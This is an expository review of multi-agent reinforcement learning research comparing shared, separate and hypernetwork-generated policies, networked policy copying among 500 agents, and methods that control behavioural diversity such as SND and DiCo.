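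The hypernetworks had more trainable weights, which could have given them an advantage, so Tessera and colleagues enlarged the ordinary shared networks to have the same number. This made them about ten times as large as the policies that the hypernetwork generated, but they still did worse. Halving the hypernetwork's hidden layer slowed its learning but didn't lower its final return. In another test, much of the benefit disappeared when the agents' gradients were no longer kept separate. This result is better evidence for the proposed explanation than the lower variation in updates.

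Dispersion is still a small task, and each agent received an individual reward for the food it collected. The results therefore don't show whether a hypernetwork would help as much with a team reward.

### Tasks that reward similar behaviour

A method that separates agents could hurt performance on tasks where they should behave alike. Tessera and colleagues tested this on SMAX, a simplified version of the StarCraft combat tasks, with teams of up to 20 agents. Earlier studies had found that shared networks work best on such tasks. The hypernetworks matched shared networks on all four maps after 10 million steps. However, the agents had a memory component whose weights the hypernetwork didn't generate, so part of each agent's network was still shared in the ordinary way.

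In a navigation task, two, four or eight agents had to reach assigned goals, which could be the same for every agent, different for each, or a mix of the two. The hypernetworks did as well as separate and ordinary shared networks in most cases, and outperformed the other networks with eight agents. Ordinary shared networks with identifiers also did well with two and four agents, even when every agent had a different goal. Tessera and colleagues suggest that the reward made this easier, because agents received feedback at every step on how close they were to their goals. In Dispersion, agents received a positive reward only when they reached food.

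The number of different roles may matter more to an ordinary shared network than the number of agents. In Blind Particle Spread, each agent has to reach a landmark of its own colour but can't observe any agent's colour, including its own, so the agents must learn from reward which identifier goes with which landmark. The table gives typical total rewards over five seeds, excluding the highest and lowest quarters of results. Higher values (closer to zero) are better.

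| Team | Separate networks | Shared network with identifiers | Hypernetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 agents, 3 equal groups | −217 | −228 | −191 |
| 30 agents, 3 equal groups | −415 | −430 | −398 |
| 30 agents, 5 equal groups | −403 | −835 | −418 |
| 30 agents, 5 unequal groups | −411 | −781 | −390 |

With three groups, a shared network with agent identifiers did almost as well as separate networks, even for 30 agents. With five groups, the shared network's losses roughly doubled, while separate networks and hypernetworks did about as well as before. The shared network's estimated score of −835 is imprecise (95% confidence interval −1,446 to −534), but the whole interval is worse than the results for separate networks. Most of the differences between hypernetworks and separate networks are within the margin of error. Tessera and colleagues tuned the hypernetwork's settings for each version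 of the task, but used settings from earlier work for the other methods.

The hypernetwork's benefit over separate networks was also modest on simulated robots whose body parts act as separate agents. In four tasks with a different learning algorithm, it clearly beat separate policy networks only on a four-legged robot, where its typical return was 5,887 compared with 5,270. It was more useful as a way to share a network, because it was the only method with a shared policy network that learned stably on a humanoid robot controlled by 17 agents.

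### The cost of generating weights

A hypernetwork can be much larger than the networks it generates. For example, a hypernetwork with 64 hidden units might generate a policy layer that connects 64 units to another 64. That layer has 4,096 weights, and the hypernetwork needs 64 weights to generate each one, or about 262,000 in total. Separate networks for the four agents in Dispersion would use about 16,000 weights for the same layer, and would reach 262,000 only with 64 agents.

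The comparison reverses in large teams. Each extra agent adds a whole network if the networks are separate, and a list of weights if the hypernetwork is linear. If the hypernetwork has a hidden layer, each extra agent adds only a short code, which is four or eight numbers long in Dispersion. Tessera and colleagues calculated the totals for 4 to 1,024 agents and found that the hidden-layer version stayed almost constant in size. They suggest reducing its starting size by generating the weights in chunks or in a compressed form.

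In tests on one graphics processor, the hypernetwork's speed and memory use fell between those of an ordinary shared network and those of separate networks. The tests measured the networks while they chose actions, not while they trained. Tessera and colleagues expect the gap to be wider in practice, because training separate networks also involves moving and updating many sets of weights.

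## Target coverage and shape formation with 500 learning agents

Agents with separate networks can still behave alike if they copy one another's policies. The thesis *Networked Communication for Decentralised Agents in Mean-Field Games and Control* (Benjamin, 2025) measured the effects of copying in populations of 500 agents on a 20 by 20 grid. Agents that copied from their neighbours did best in all four anti-coordination games. Among these agents, those with fewer neighbours to copy from often earned more than those with many.

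### Six rewards based on crowding

At each step, an agent moves one cell up, down, left or right, or stays still. Its reward depends on μ(s), the share of all agents in its cell s. In the beach bar game, d(s) is the distance from the cell to a bar at the centre of the grid, and D is the greatest possible distance.

| Game | Reward | If the agent doesn't qualify | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disperse | −ln μ(s) if the agent stays still | −1 | Even spread over the grid |
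| Target coverage | −ln μ(s) if it stays still at one of four corner targets | −1 | A quarter of the agents at each target |
| Beach bar | D − d(s) − ln μ(s) if it stays still | −1 | A crowd that thins out with distance from the bar |
| Shape formation | −ln μ(s) if it stays still at distance 3 from a centre point | −1 | Even spread around the ring |
| Cluster | ln μ(s) | (all agents qualify) | Everyone in one cell |
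| Target selection | μ(s) at a corner target with at least one other agent | −1 | Everyone at one target |

The first four are anti-coordination games and the last two are coordination games. Benjamin rescaled all the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, but the values calculated here use the original rewards.

If every agent in disperse stays still, a share μ(s) of the population earns −ln μ(s) in each cell. The average reward is therefore

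−Σₛ μ(s) ln μ(s),

which is the entropy of the agents' distribution, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread. In cluster, the average reward is Σₛ μ(s) ln μ(s), the same quantity with the opposite sign. A distribution that is ideal for one game is the worst possible for the other.

The same formula gives the average reward in target coverage when all the agents stand still at targets. This average is 0 if they are all at one target, ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if they split evenly between two, and ln 4 ≈ 1.39 if they split evenly among all four.

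Identical policies can come very close to this maximum. If each of the 500 agents picks a target uniformly at random, the expected average is 1.383, which is 0.003 below ln 4. A deterministic policy can also work. If the agents start evenly spread over the grid and each goes to the nearest corner and stays there, 125 end up at each target. The 500 agents therefore hardly need different policies to cover the targets, but they still have to learn a suitable one, and they could instead all learn to head for the same corner.

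Identical policies lose more in disperse, which has almost as many cells as agents. The best arrangement of 500 agents over 400 cells has one agent in each of 300 cells and two in each of the other 100, for an average reward of 5.94. Agents scattered uniformly at random average 5.53, or 7% less.

In the beach bar game, μ(s) is proportional to e^(−d(s)) in the best distribution, so a cell one unit further from the bar holds about 37% as many agents. Every occupied cell then gives the same reward, because the smaller crowd exactly offsets the extra distance.

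Selfish agents would also want to keep to the best distribution in these games, unlike the drivers choosing between a wide road and a narrow one. An agent that joins n others in a cell lowers each of their rewards by about 1/n, so together they lose about 1. A selfish agent ignores this loss, but the loss is nearly the same in every crowded cell, so ignoring it doesn't distort the agent's choice. Benjamin notes that the best outcome for the group is an equilibrium for selfish agents in all six games.

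Each coordination game has multiple equally good outcomes (400 in cluster and four in target selection), and the agents have to settle on one. In cluster, they usually gathered in a corner even though the reward treats all cells alike. An agent in a corner cell remains there if it stays still or tries either of the two moves into a wall, so three of the five actions keep it in place. In an interior cell, only staying still does. Exploring agents therefore drift towards the corners, and the reward strengthens any crowd that forms there.

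### Three ways of learning

Benjamin compared independent learners, a central learner and networked learners, with five random seeds for each.

Independent learners each train their own network and never communicate. With a central learner, one agent trains a network and every other agent gets a copy, so all agents have identical policies. Networked learners each train their own network, then tend to adopt the policies of neighbours that scored better.

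Each network takes in the agent's row and column and the share of agents in each of the 400 cells. It outputs a value for each of the five actions, and the policy gives higher-valued actions higher probabilities. Networked agents estimate these shares from what they and their neighbours can see. The estimates mattered little, since networked populations did about as well when Benjamin replaced them with zeros.

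Training ran for 150 iterations without resets. In each iteration, an agent collected 20 steps of experience and updated its network 20 times. Each agent trained on 3,000 steps in total, whereas Tessera and colleagues gave their four food-collecting agents 20 million. Benjamin chose settings at the low end of those tried during development, to show that copying works even when agents estimate the values of actions poorly. The experiments therefore mainly compare how fast the populations learn, and don't establish what independent learners could achieve with longer training.

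The central learner trained on the true average reward of the population, while networked agents estimated this average from the rewards of agents within range. Each agent's reward makes up only 0.2% of an average over 500 agents, so an agent that moves at the wrong moment may still see a high average and learn that moving was a good choice.

### One round of copying

Networked agents can communicate with any agent within a fixed radius. Benjamin tested radii of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 times the length of the grid's diagonal. Even the smallest radius, about five cells, lets an agent in the middle of an evenly spread population reach about 110 others. The largest covers the whole grid.

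After the agents update their networks, copying works as follows:

1. Each agent acts for 20 more steps and adds up its own discounted rewards to get a score, σ.
2. It sends its network's weights and its score to every agent within range.
3. Each agent chooses among its own policy and the ones it received, picking a policy with score σ with probability proportional to e^(σ/τ), where τ is the copying temperature.
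4. It replaces its network with the one it chose, then trains that copy on its own experience in the next iteration.

The temperature determines how strongly the choice favours high scores. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, scores can range from 0 to about 8.8. Suppose an agent's own policy scores 4.0 and it receives two others that score 4.9 and 5.0. The table gives the probability that it adopts each policy.

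| Temperature | Own policy (4.0) | Neighbour's policy (4.9) | Neighbour's policy (5.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | almost 0% | 27% | 73% |
| 1 | 16% | 40% | 44% |

In the main experiments, the temperature rose steadily from 0.001 to 1 over the 150 iterations. Early in training, policies differ a lot in quality, so it makes sense for agents to copy the best one in range. Later, score differences increasingly reflect luck during the 20 test steps, and a higher temperature stops agents from all adopting one lucky policy.

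The agents train on an estimate of the average reward but choose which policies to copy by individual scores. A policy that makes its agent move around gets a low score even when the rest of the population is doing well, so it is less likely to spread. Copying can therefore correct some of the mistakes agents make when they learn from an average.

The scheme comes from Benjamin and Abate's earlier work on selfish agents, *Networked Communication for Mean-Field Games with Function Approximation and Empirical Mean-Field Estimation*. Benjamin reports that selfish agents that copied from neighbours earned more than independent ones, even in an anti-coordination game.

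### What the populations learned

The table summarises the main results, in which networked agents had one round of copying per iteration.

| Games | Independent learners | Central learner | Networked learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disperse, target coverage, beach bar | Little or no improvement | Little or no improvement | Best at every radius |
| Shape formation | Little or no improvement | Worse than independent learners | Best at every radius |
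| Cluster, target selection | Little or no improvement | Better than networked learners with radii up to 0.6 | Better with larger radii |

In the coordination games, agents with larger radii did better, as one would expect when agents have to agree on a meeting place. But agents with smaller radii did better in target coverage, and sometimes to a lesser extent in the other anti-coordination games. Benjamin cautions that these differences were not necessarily significant. Networked learners had a much clearer advantage over the other two kinds in the anti-coordination games.

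The central learner's results also varied more between runs than those of networked learners in target selection, disperse and beach bar. Benjamin attributes this to the central learner passing every update, good or bad, to the whole population.

### Learning to stand still, then spreading out

Benjamin attributes the results to two stages of learning. At first, most agents move too much or are in the wrong places, and copying quickly spreads policies that avoid these mistakes. Once the agents have learned to stand still in the right places, further copying brings little improvement and makes their behaviour more alike.

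Calculating the rewards for each stage supports this account. In disperse, agents that are scattered over the grid and choose among the five actions at random stay still a fifth of the time and earn about 0.3 on average. If they all learn to stay still, they earn about 5.5, and a perfect arrangement would add only another 0.4. Most of the gain therefore comes from every agent learning the same behavior, staying still, even though disperse is an anti-coordination game.

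In target coverage, agents that wander at random earn about −0.99, because they are seldom at a target and usually moving. They would earn 0 if they all stood still at the same corner, and 1.39 if they spread evenly over all four. Learning to reach a corner and stay there therefore adds about 1, and spreading out adds another 1.39. Agents can copy the first skill from any agent that has learned it, but they may lose the benefit of spreading out if they all copy the same one.

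Suppose 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the agents are at the four targets, for an average reward of 1.28. Those at the least crowded target earn the most, 2.30 each. If every agent copied one of them, and the copied policy led to that target from anywhere on the grid, all 500 would end up there and earn nothing. For an even split, only 100 agents need to move from the two most crowded targets to the other two. Some copying could improve the distribution, but too much would overcrowd the target that had the fewest agents.

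The distance between the targets helps explain why the radius mattered most in this game. Neighbouring corners are about 0.71 of the grid's diagonal apart, so agents waiting at different corners can't copy directly from one another with a radius of 0.6 or less, although agents between the corners may pass policies on. With a radius of 1.0, every agent can copy from every other. In shape formation, opposite points of the ring are six cells apart, or about 0.22 of the diagonal. Even the smallest radius covers most of the ring, so changing the radius should have less effect once the ring has formed.

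Copying over long distances may also fail because a policy's score reflects only the places its agent visited during the 20 test steps. An agent waiting at one corner can get a high score even if its network would do badly at another. If an agent at the opposite corner adopts that network, it may leave a target where it was doing well. This would lower the reward even if the agents' behaviour didn't become more alike. Benjamin measured returns in these games but not how similarly the agents behaved, so the results can't separate the two explanations.

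### More copying and less copying

Benjamin also tried 10 and 50 communication rounds per iteration instead of one. Extra rounds can greatly reduce the number of different policies in a population. If all 500 agents are within range of one another and all their policies score the same, each agent copies at random, and about 316 of the original 500 policies remain after one round, about 80 after 10 and about 20 after 50. Fewer remain when scores differ. The agents then train their copies separately, which makes the networks differ again.

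With ten rounds, agents with small radii did almost as well in the coordination games as those with large radii, though their results varied more between runs. Every networked population now appeared to beat the central learner in target selection. But agents with radii of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 earned slightly less in target coverage than they had with one round, as did agents with a radius of 0.2 in shape formation.

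Increasing the number of rounds from ten to 50 made little further difference. The clearest changes in the anti-coordination games were losses, at a radius of 1.0 in disperse and at radii of 0.2, 0.8 and 1.0 in beach bar. These losses occurred even though the extra rounds gave agents better estimates of the average reward and of the crowd.

In another test, each communication link failed 90% of the time, so an agent that could normally hear from all 499 others would hear from about 50 in a round. The networked populations' returns changed little. In shape formation, populations with several of the radii appeared to do slightly better than with working links, but not significantly. Agents with a radius of 0.2 did worse in that game, probably because they had too few policies to choose from and learned almost independently. The central learner learned more slowly even in the cluster game, where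 it had previously matched the best networked populations.

Finally, Benjamin set the copying temperature close to zero throughout training, so that agents always adopted the highest-scoring policy in range. Networked populations still beat independent and central learners in every game except cluster, but they generally earned less reward than with the rising temperature, and their results varied more. Adopting a single policy can lower reward in an anti-coordination game because agents lose diversity. However, 20 steps are too few to identify the best policy reliably, so agents can also adopt a poor one by chance, which can lower reward in any game. The drop in reward therefore can't be attributed entirely to agents behaving alike.

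### The formal argument for copying

Benjamin also proved that copying speeds up learning under certain assumptions. The proofs write an agent's return as

V = h(b, f),

where b is the quality of its policy regardless of how many other agents use it. In an anti-coordination game, f increases with the number of agents whose policies differ from the agent's own, and h increases with both b and f. In a coordination game, f instead increases with the number of agents whose policies match.

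One theorem compares networked learners with a central learner. It assumes that all policies differ before copying begins, that the scores rank them correctly, and that copying continues until all the networked agents have the same policy. The central learner passes on an arbitrary update, whose expected quality is the average across updates. Copying favours policies with higher scores, so the expected quality of the networked agents' final policy is at least as high. Both populations end up with identical policies, so the theorem shows the benefit of choosing a good policy but doesn't address the disadvantage of sharing it.

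Another theorem compares networked learners with independent learners in anti-coordination games. Here copying has a cost, because it reduces the number of different policies. The proof deals with this by assuming that any gain in quality outweighs any loss of diversity:

h(b + Δb, f − Δf) > h(b, f) for all Δb > 0 and Δf > 0.

This assumption is too strong. Suppose the return is quality times diversity, h = b × f, and both start at 1. If copying raises quality to 1.1 but halves diversity, the return falls from 1 to 0.55. The assumption also fails for every other continuous h that increases with diversity. As the gain in quality shrinks towards zero, the return approaches h(b, f − Δf), which is lower than h(b, f), so a small enough gain can't make up for the lost diversity.

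Benjamin argues that the assumption holds throughout disperse, target coverage and shape formation, because agents earn nothing for spreading out unless they stay still, and in the last two games they must also be in the right place. But this makes only some gains in quality more valuable than diversity. Suppose the agents in target coverage are split evenly among the four corners, and each stays still half the time and bumps into the walls the other half. They earn 0.5 × 1.39 − 0.5 = 0.19 on average. If they all moved to one corner and stayed still 51% of the time, they would earn −0.49. They would be slightly better at standing still, but the loss of diversity would lower their reward by far more than this improvement raised it.

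In the beach bar game, Benjamin accepts that the assumption can fail near the bar. Moving one unit closer raises the reward by 1, but crowding outweighs this gain if the closer cell is more than e (about 2.7) times as crowded.

The thesis also limits the assumption to the period before any agent's policy has reached the highest possible quality, a condition that an earlier version of the proof lacked. Benjamin suggests that agents could stop copying once they reach that point. This fits the two-stage explanation but doesn't remove the problem with small gains. It would be more plausible to assume only that, early in training, the typical gain from a round of copying exceeds the typical loss.

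### Matching policies and shared places

The formal definition of diversity counts agents with exactly matching policies, while the rewards depend on how many agents are in the same place, so a group can do well by one measure and badly by the other.

Five hundred separately trained networks have the maximum formal diversity, but their agents earn 0 if they all go to the same corner. The agents can earn the full 1.39 if they all follow the nearest-corner rule, even though formal diversity is then at its minimum.

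Benjamin notes that the definition could instead measure how similar policies are, or compare only the parts that matter for the game. Even then, two policies in target coverage may give similar probabilities in most cells and still lead agents to different corners.

The definition also leaves out population size. Under the formula V = h(b, f), agents get a lower return whenever they match, however many agents there are, although Benjamin accepts that one shared policy can be optimal in an infinite population. The formula is therefore a better description of the loss from copying in a small team than among 500 agents.

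### Separating sameness from poor selection

The central learner's poor results in the anti-coordination games may not be due to identical policies alone. The central learner also passes on its updates without checking whether they are any good, and it learns from much less experience. In each iteration, it trains on 20 steps from one agent, while a networked population collects 10,000 steps and produces 500 candidate policies.

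An ordinary shared network learns from every agent's experience, so the central learner's results don't show how one would perform in these games.

The test with a near-zero copying temperature allows a fairer comparison. With a radius of 1.0, all the agents can communicate with one another, so one round of copying gives them all the highest-scoring policy. They then use identical policies for the next 20 steps, over which Benjamin measured returns. This population still beat both the central learner and the independent learners in all four anti-coordination games, so identical policies alone can't explain why the central learner barely improved. Selecting from 500 separately trained policies made a large difference.

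The differences between radii are better evidence about the harm of identical policies, because the networked populations all select policies by score and differ mainly in how far the policies can spread. In target coverage, both a larger radius and extra rounds of copying tended to lower the reward, as expected if agents lose diversity. This effect was small compared with the benefit of copying at all.

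The comparison is somewhat confounded because the radius also changes the reward that agents train on. An agent with a small radius averages rewards over fewer neighbours, so its own actions affect the average more. When Benjamin trained agents on their own rewards alone, those with radii of 0.2 and 0.4 learned more slowly in target coverage. Local averaging had therefore helped these agents, and may explain part of their advantage over agents with larger radii.

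### Why separate networks were not enough

The independent learners started with 500 different networks and never copied one another, so they kept the maximum diversity under the formal definition. They still barely improved in any of the games. Diversity does little for agents that haven't learned to stay still or find the targets.

Independent learners, which trained on their own rewards, did no better when they were given the true average reward or could observe the true distribution of agents. Networked learners did well without either, which suggests that they benefited mainly from copying policies rather than from better information.

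Benjamin's independent learners may have needed more training, since the separate networks that succeeded in Tessera and colleagues' food-collecting task trained for thousands of times as many steps. Copying lets each agent benefit from what hundreds of others have tried, which matters most when training is short.

The scheme depends on honest and accurate scores. Benjamin warns that faulty or hostile agents could spread bad policies by broadcasting false information, but does not test how many it would take. When the temperature is close to zero, one agent that reports a false high score could pass its policy to every agent in range. A smaller radius would limit how many agents adopt that policy in one round.

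## Simulated robots and methods that push agents apart

Small teams of simulated robots can do well with a shared network even when they have to spread out. A common test is Simple Spread, in which several agents move around a square and must cover as many landmarks as there are agents. If two agents go to the same landmark, another landmark stays empty.

In *Policy Diagnosis via Measuring Role Diversity in Cooperative Multi-agent RL*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained agents on this and other tasks with VDN. They compared separate networks, one shared network, and partly shared networks, in which each agent had its own input layer but shared the memory component with the others. They ran each version with eight random seeds. The table gives the rise in reward from the point where the versions began to differ to the end of training.

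| Task | Separate | Partly shared | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread | 142.9 | 176.4 | 198.0 |
| Tag | 57.3 | 60.9 | 59.2 |
| Adversary | 5.7 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| DoubleSpread-2 | 53.2 | 34.6 | 15.9 |
| DoubleSpread-4 | 192.4 | 91.3 | 5.3 |

In Simple Spread, the shared network gained 39% more than the separate networks. Its lead grew in the second half of training, when its reward rose by another 44 points while the separate networks' reward rose by only 6.

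Hu and colleagues don't explain how agents with a shared network reached different landmarks, or say whether the agents had identifiers. The agents' positions could have been enough to separate them. Suppose two agents start at random points on a line with a landmark at each end. If each goes to the nearer landmark, they separate only when they start in different halves, which happens half the time. If they can also see each other, each can take the left landmark when the other agent is to its right, and the right landmark otherwise. This separates them unless they start at the same point. Amir and colleagues' goal-capturing robots also succeeded with a shared network once they could sense one another.

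In DoubleSpread, by contrast, separate networks gained 3 times as much as a shared one in the first version and 36 times as much in the second. Hu and colleagues don't describe the rules of DoubleSpread, so it is hard to say what makes it different. The results also depend on the learning algorithm. On DoubleSpread-4, a shared network reached a reward of 505 with MAPPO, compared with 261 for separate networks. With IA2C, a simpler policy-gradient method, a shared network reached 106 and separate networks reached 481.

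Hu and colleagues argue that the best choice depends on a task's role diversity. To measure it, they average each agent's action probabilities over a period of time, then calculate how far apart the averages are for each pair of agents. Simple Spread had the lowest value of the first four tasks in the table, 14.1, which fits the theory. But sharing a network did no harm in Adversary, even though its value was higher than DoubleSpread-2's (18.3 against 17.6).

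Hu and colleagues calculated role diversity from agents they had already trained with separate networks, so a designer can't use it to avoid that training. The measure also compares what agents did in different situations, so two robots with identical policies can have high role diversity if they start in different places.

### Representing a policy and learning it

Terry and colleagues proved that a shared network can represent any set of separate policies if it is given agent identifiers. Their argument also works without identifiers if the agents' observations never overlap, as with robots that stay in different rooms.

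Terry and colleagues describe this as allowing convergence to optimal policies, but their proof doesn't involve training. It builds the shared policy by copying the best separate policies, which a learning algorithm has to find by trial and error. During training, the agents' updates to shared weights can interfere with each other, as in the matrix games.

Agents with identifiers may also never gather the experience they need to learn different behaviours. An untrained network usually responds to every identifier in nearly the same way, so the agents start out behaving alike. Suppose there is food in a nearby room and in three distant ones. If all four agents first find food in the nearby room, training makes each of them more likely to go back there. Some setting of the weights would send each agent to a different room, but the agents receive no reward that would lead training towards it.

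### Measuring differences between policies

System Neural Diversity (SND), the measure by Bettini, Shankar and Prorok, compares what different agents would do with the same observation. For agents i and j, it averages the distance between their policies over a set of observations O:

d(i, j) = (1/|O|) Σₒ W₂(πᵢ(o), πⱼ(o)).

It then averages these distances over all pairs of agents. With n agents there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so

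SND = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ d(i, j).

W₂ is the Wasserstein distance, which roughly measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the policies are deterministic, it equals the distance between their actions.

Suppose three robots can push themselves left or right along a line. For one observation, they choose forces of −1, 0 and 1. The distances between pairs are 1, 1 and 2, which average 4/3. For a second observation, all three choose 1, so the distances are zero. SND is the average over the two observations, 2/3.

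SND is zero for identical policies, even when random draws lead the agents to choose different actions. It doesn't grow just because a team is larger. If every pair of agents is the same distance apart, SND equals that distance for any number of agents. It depends on the units of the actions and on the observations in O, so a value of 6 in one task can't be compared directly with 0.2 in another.

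### Choosing a level of diversity

Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Diversity Control (DiCo), which lets a designer choose a team's SND. Each agent's policy is the sum of a shared policy s and the agent's own deviation vᵢ:

πᵢ(o) = s(o) + (D/d) × vᵢ(o).

D is the diversity the designer wants, and d is the current SND of the deviations. Suppose the shared policy gives a force of 0.2, and two agents' deviations are 0.1 and −0.1. The deviations are 0.2 apart, so if D is 1, DiCo multiplies them by 5. The agents' forces become 0.7 and −0.3, which are 1 apart.

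The shared policy cancels out when one agent's action is subtracted from another's, so multiplying every deviation by D/d multiplies every distance by the same factor. The team's diversity therefore becomes d × D/d = D. If D is zero, only a shared policy without identifiers remains.

DiCo fixes only the average difference over observations, so agents can learn which observations to respond to differently. If two observations are equally common and D is 1, the agents can act identically after one and be 2 apart after the other. DiCo estimates d from recent training data, so the measured diversity can overshoot or fluctuate before it settles.

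In the first experiment, two agents each had to reach their own goal. Both could see where the two goals were, but neither could see which was its own. In Simple Spread, agents can use their positions to divide up the landmarks, because it doesn't matter which agent covers which. In this task, only one assignment earns the full reward, and agents can't infer it from their positions.

Agents with identical policies learned to settle halfway between the goals. As D increased, the reward rose because the agents could go to different goals. They learned to act differently mainly in the area between the goals, where they needed to travel in opposite directions, and to act alike where both goals lay in the same direction. With D at 1.5, learning became unstable because the agents had to differ so much on average that they couldn't act alike even where they needed to.

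When both agents had the same goal, identical policies did best. Forcing them to differ reduced their reward, and with D at 1 only one of them reached the goal. Setting D too high can therefore be as harmful in a coordination task as setting it too low in an anti-coordination task.

Bettini and colleagues then compared identical policies, DiCo and unconstrained policies on four other tasks. The unconstrained policies also combined a shared part with individual deviations, but did not rescale the deviations.

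| Task | Identical policies | Unconstrained policies | Best results with DiCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion: four agents collect four pieces of food | Moved as a group from piece to piece | Two agents sometimes chased the same piece | Each agent went to a different piece (D = 6) |
| Sampling: three agents visit new cells | Stayed together | Sometimes revisited one another's cells | Spread out most widely (D = 5) |
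| Tag: two agents chase a third | Both ran straight at it | Both ran straight at it | Cut off its escape, for almost twice the reward (D = 0.6) |
| Reverse Transport: four agents push a package from inside | Learned quickly | Learned more slowly | Learned quickly (D = 0.1) |

In Dispersion and Sampling, all the agents started in the same place, so agents with identical policies had the same observation and took nearly the same action. Dispersion is the food-collecting task that Tessera and colleagues used, but here the agents received a team reward. Individual deviations alone weren't enough to reach the best result within the training time.

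These comparisons may make DiCo look somewhat better than it is. D is an extra setting, and its best value differed from task to task, so trying several values gives DiCo more chances to do well. Each version also ran with only three to five seeds. Bettini and colleagues accept that choosing D takes some knowledge of the task, and suggest setting a minimum or maximum instead of an exact value.

Bettini and colleagues present DiCo as leaving the learning objective unchanged, but when a simulator limits the size of actions, they add a penalty for choosing actions outside the permitted range. Without the penalty, agents could satisfy the diversity requirement by choosing extreme forces that the simulator then cuts back to the limit. The policies would differ by D, but the robots' movements would differ by less.

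### Football with chosen diversity

*The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok, 2024) applied DiCo to simulated football. Teams of two or five players trained against scripted opponents that became stronger during training. A team's result was 1 if it scored in every match and −1 if its opponents scored in every match.

In the five-player game where players could move the ball only by running into it, teams with a chosen level of diversity averaged about 1, while teams with identical policies averaged 0.75. One player on the diverse team learned to stay near its own goal and block attacks, though the players had identical bodies and no one had assigned it that role. When players could also kick, teams with a chosen level of diversity again did best. Teams with unconstrained diversity became extremely diverse and failed to learn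 the task.

More diversity wasn't always better. In the two-player game without kicking, a D of 0.2 beat both 0.1 and 0.5. Players need to share skills such as dribbling, and forcing their policies too far apart makes that harder.

Bettini and colleagues also played their best diverse team of five against their best identical-policy team. Both had scored in nearly every match against the scripted opponents, so at least one run with identical policies did much better than the average of 0.75. The diverse team won 50.6% of 10,000 matches, and the other team may have won fewer than the remaining 49.4% because matches could end without a goal. Playing so many matches removes most of the luck in individual games, but the comparison involves only one trained team of each kind. With three training runs per setting, the difference between the teams may partly reflect luck in training.

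Another experiment gave the five players different bodies: a large, slow goalkeeper, two average defenders and two small, fast attackers. Agents with identical policies learned to infer their roles from their starting positions, which worked only while those positions matched their bodies. When the researchers changed the formation and placed the players in random order, these agents all behaved alike, whatever their bodies, while players with individual deviations kept their roles. A shared network that received each player's size and speed might also have kept the roles, but this experiment didn't test one.

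### Sparse rewards and disruptions

The same study tested exploration in a task called Pac-Men. Four agents start where four corridors meet and can see only their immediate surroundings. The team gets a reward when an agent eats food at the end of a corridor. Two of the corridors are twice as long as the shortest, and one is three times as long.

Agents with identical policies all went to the same food. Adding an identifier to each observation let a shared network learn several roles and raised its reward, but it still learned more slowly and got less reward than a team with DiCo. Only teams with a high minimum diversity found the food at the end of the longest corridor. Terry and colleagues' theorem implies that a policy with identifiers can send each agent down a different corridor, so the shared network could have represented a better policy but didn't learn one.

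Pac-Men suits methods that force agents to differ, because differences between agents help them explore and are also part of the best solution. The result doesn't show that diversity would help agents explore a task where all of them must eventually do the same thing.

Another experiment, Dynamic Passage, tested how teams recover when a task changes. A large agent and a small agent, joined together, had to pass through two gaps in a wall. At first both gaps were wide enough for either agent, and teams with identical policies and teams with unconstrained policies both learned the task. After 100 training iterations, one gap became too narrow for the large agent, and the success rate of both kinds of team fell to about 50%.

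Over the next 600 iterations, the agents with unconstrained policies learned to send the large agent through the wide gap. The agents with identical policies didn't learn this, and their 50% success rate matches what a team would get by assigning agents to gaps at random. Both teams recovered when the researchers widened the gap again. After a second narrowing, the unconstrained team kept its full reward, while the identical team fell back to half.

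The unconstrained agents had kept the skill during the 200 iterations when they didn't need it. This result supports using individual policies, but not DiCo in particular, because the experiment didn't set a level of diversity. The agents also had different bodies, which gave them a permanent reason to take different roles.

### Rewards for being recognisable

An older approach adds a reward for behaving differently. Jiang and Lu (2021), in *The Emergence of Individuality*, train a classifier, a network that guesses which agent made a given observation. Agent i then receives

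r + α p(i | oᵢ),

where r is the team reward, oᵢ is what agent i observes, p(i | oᵢ) is the probability that the classifier gives to the right agent, and α sets the size of the bonus. If four agents all visit the same places, the classifier can only guess, and each agent gets a bonus of about α/4. An agent that spends its time somewhere the others don't go can get nearly α.

This creates a feedback loop. If one agent happens to visit the north room slightly more often than the others, the classifier learns to associate that room with it. The agent then gets a larger bonus for going there, goes more often and becomes easier to recognise. The loop can't start if the agents all behave the same way at first. Jiang and Lu therefore added two terms to the classifier's training, one that encourages confident guesses and another that encourages similar guesses for observations an agent makes close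 together in time.

They tested the method on an earlier version of Pac-Men. Even with separate networks, three of the four agents trained with QMIX again behaved alike, going to the same room and competing for its food, because all the agents learned from the same easily found reward. The bonus alone improved the reward only a little, but with both extra terms the agents went to four different rooms.

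Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a related bonus based on an agent's trajectory, the whole sequence of its observations and actions. It aims to increase the mutual information between the trajectory τ and the agent's identity:

I(τ; id) = H(τ) − H(τ | id).

H is entropy, so the expression measures how varied the trajectories are across the team, minus how varied they are for a single known agent. It is zero if all agents behave alike, however randomly. For four agents its maximum is ln 4, about 1.39, reached only when each trajectory could have come from just one agent.

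Li and colleagues also divided each agent's value function into a shared part and an individual part, with a penalty that kept the individual part small. In their version of Pac-Men, agents relied more on their individual parts to choose different corridors and more on the shared part to search for food inside the rooms.

In a direct comparison with five seeds, Li and colleagues' method beat Jiang and Lu's on three football tasks and on the four hardest of six StarCraft maps. On the other two maps, it did no better than methods without a diversity bonus. The gains can't all come from the bonus, because Li and colleagues also changed the network. When they removed the penalty on the individual parts, results on a football counterattack task got much worse, and they concluded that unlimited diversity harms cooperation. A fully shared network with identifiers also did badly on that task, even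 with the bonus, though its results on a StarCraft map were acceptable.

Bettini and colleagues argue that diversity bonuses can interfere with the task's reward and need retuning for each new task. They proposed DiCo partly for this reason, but their experiments compare it only with identical and unconstrained policies, so they don't show whether DiCo does better than a well-tuned bonus.

### When a bonus encourages useless differences

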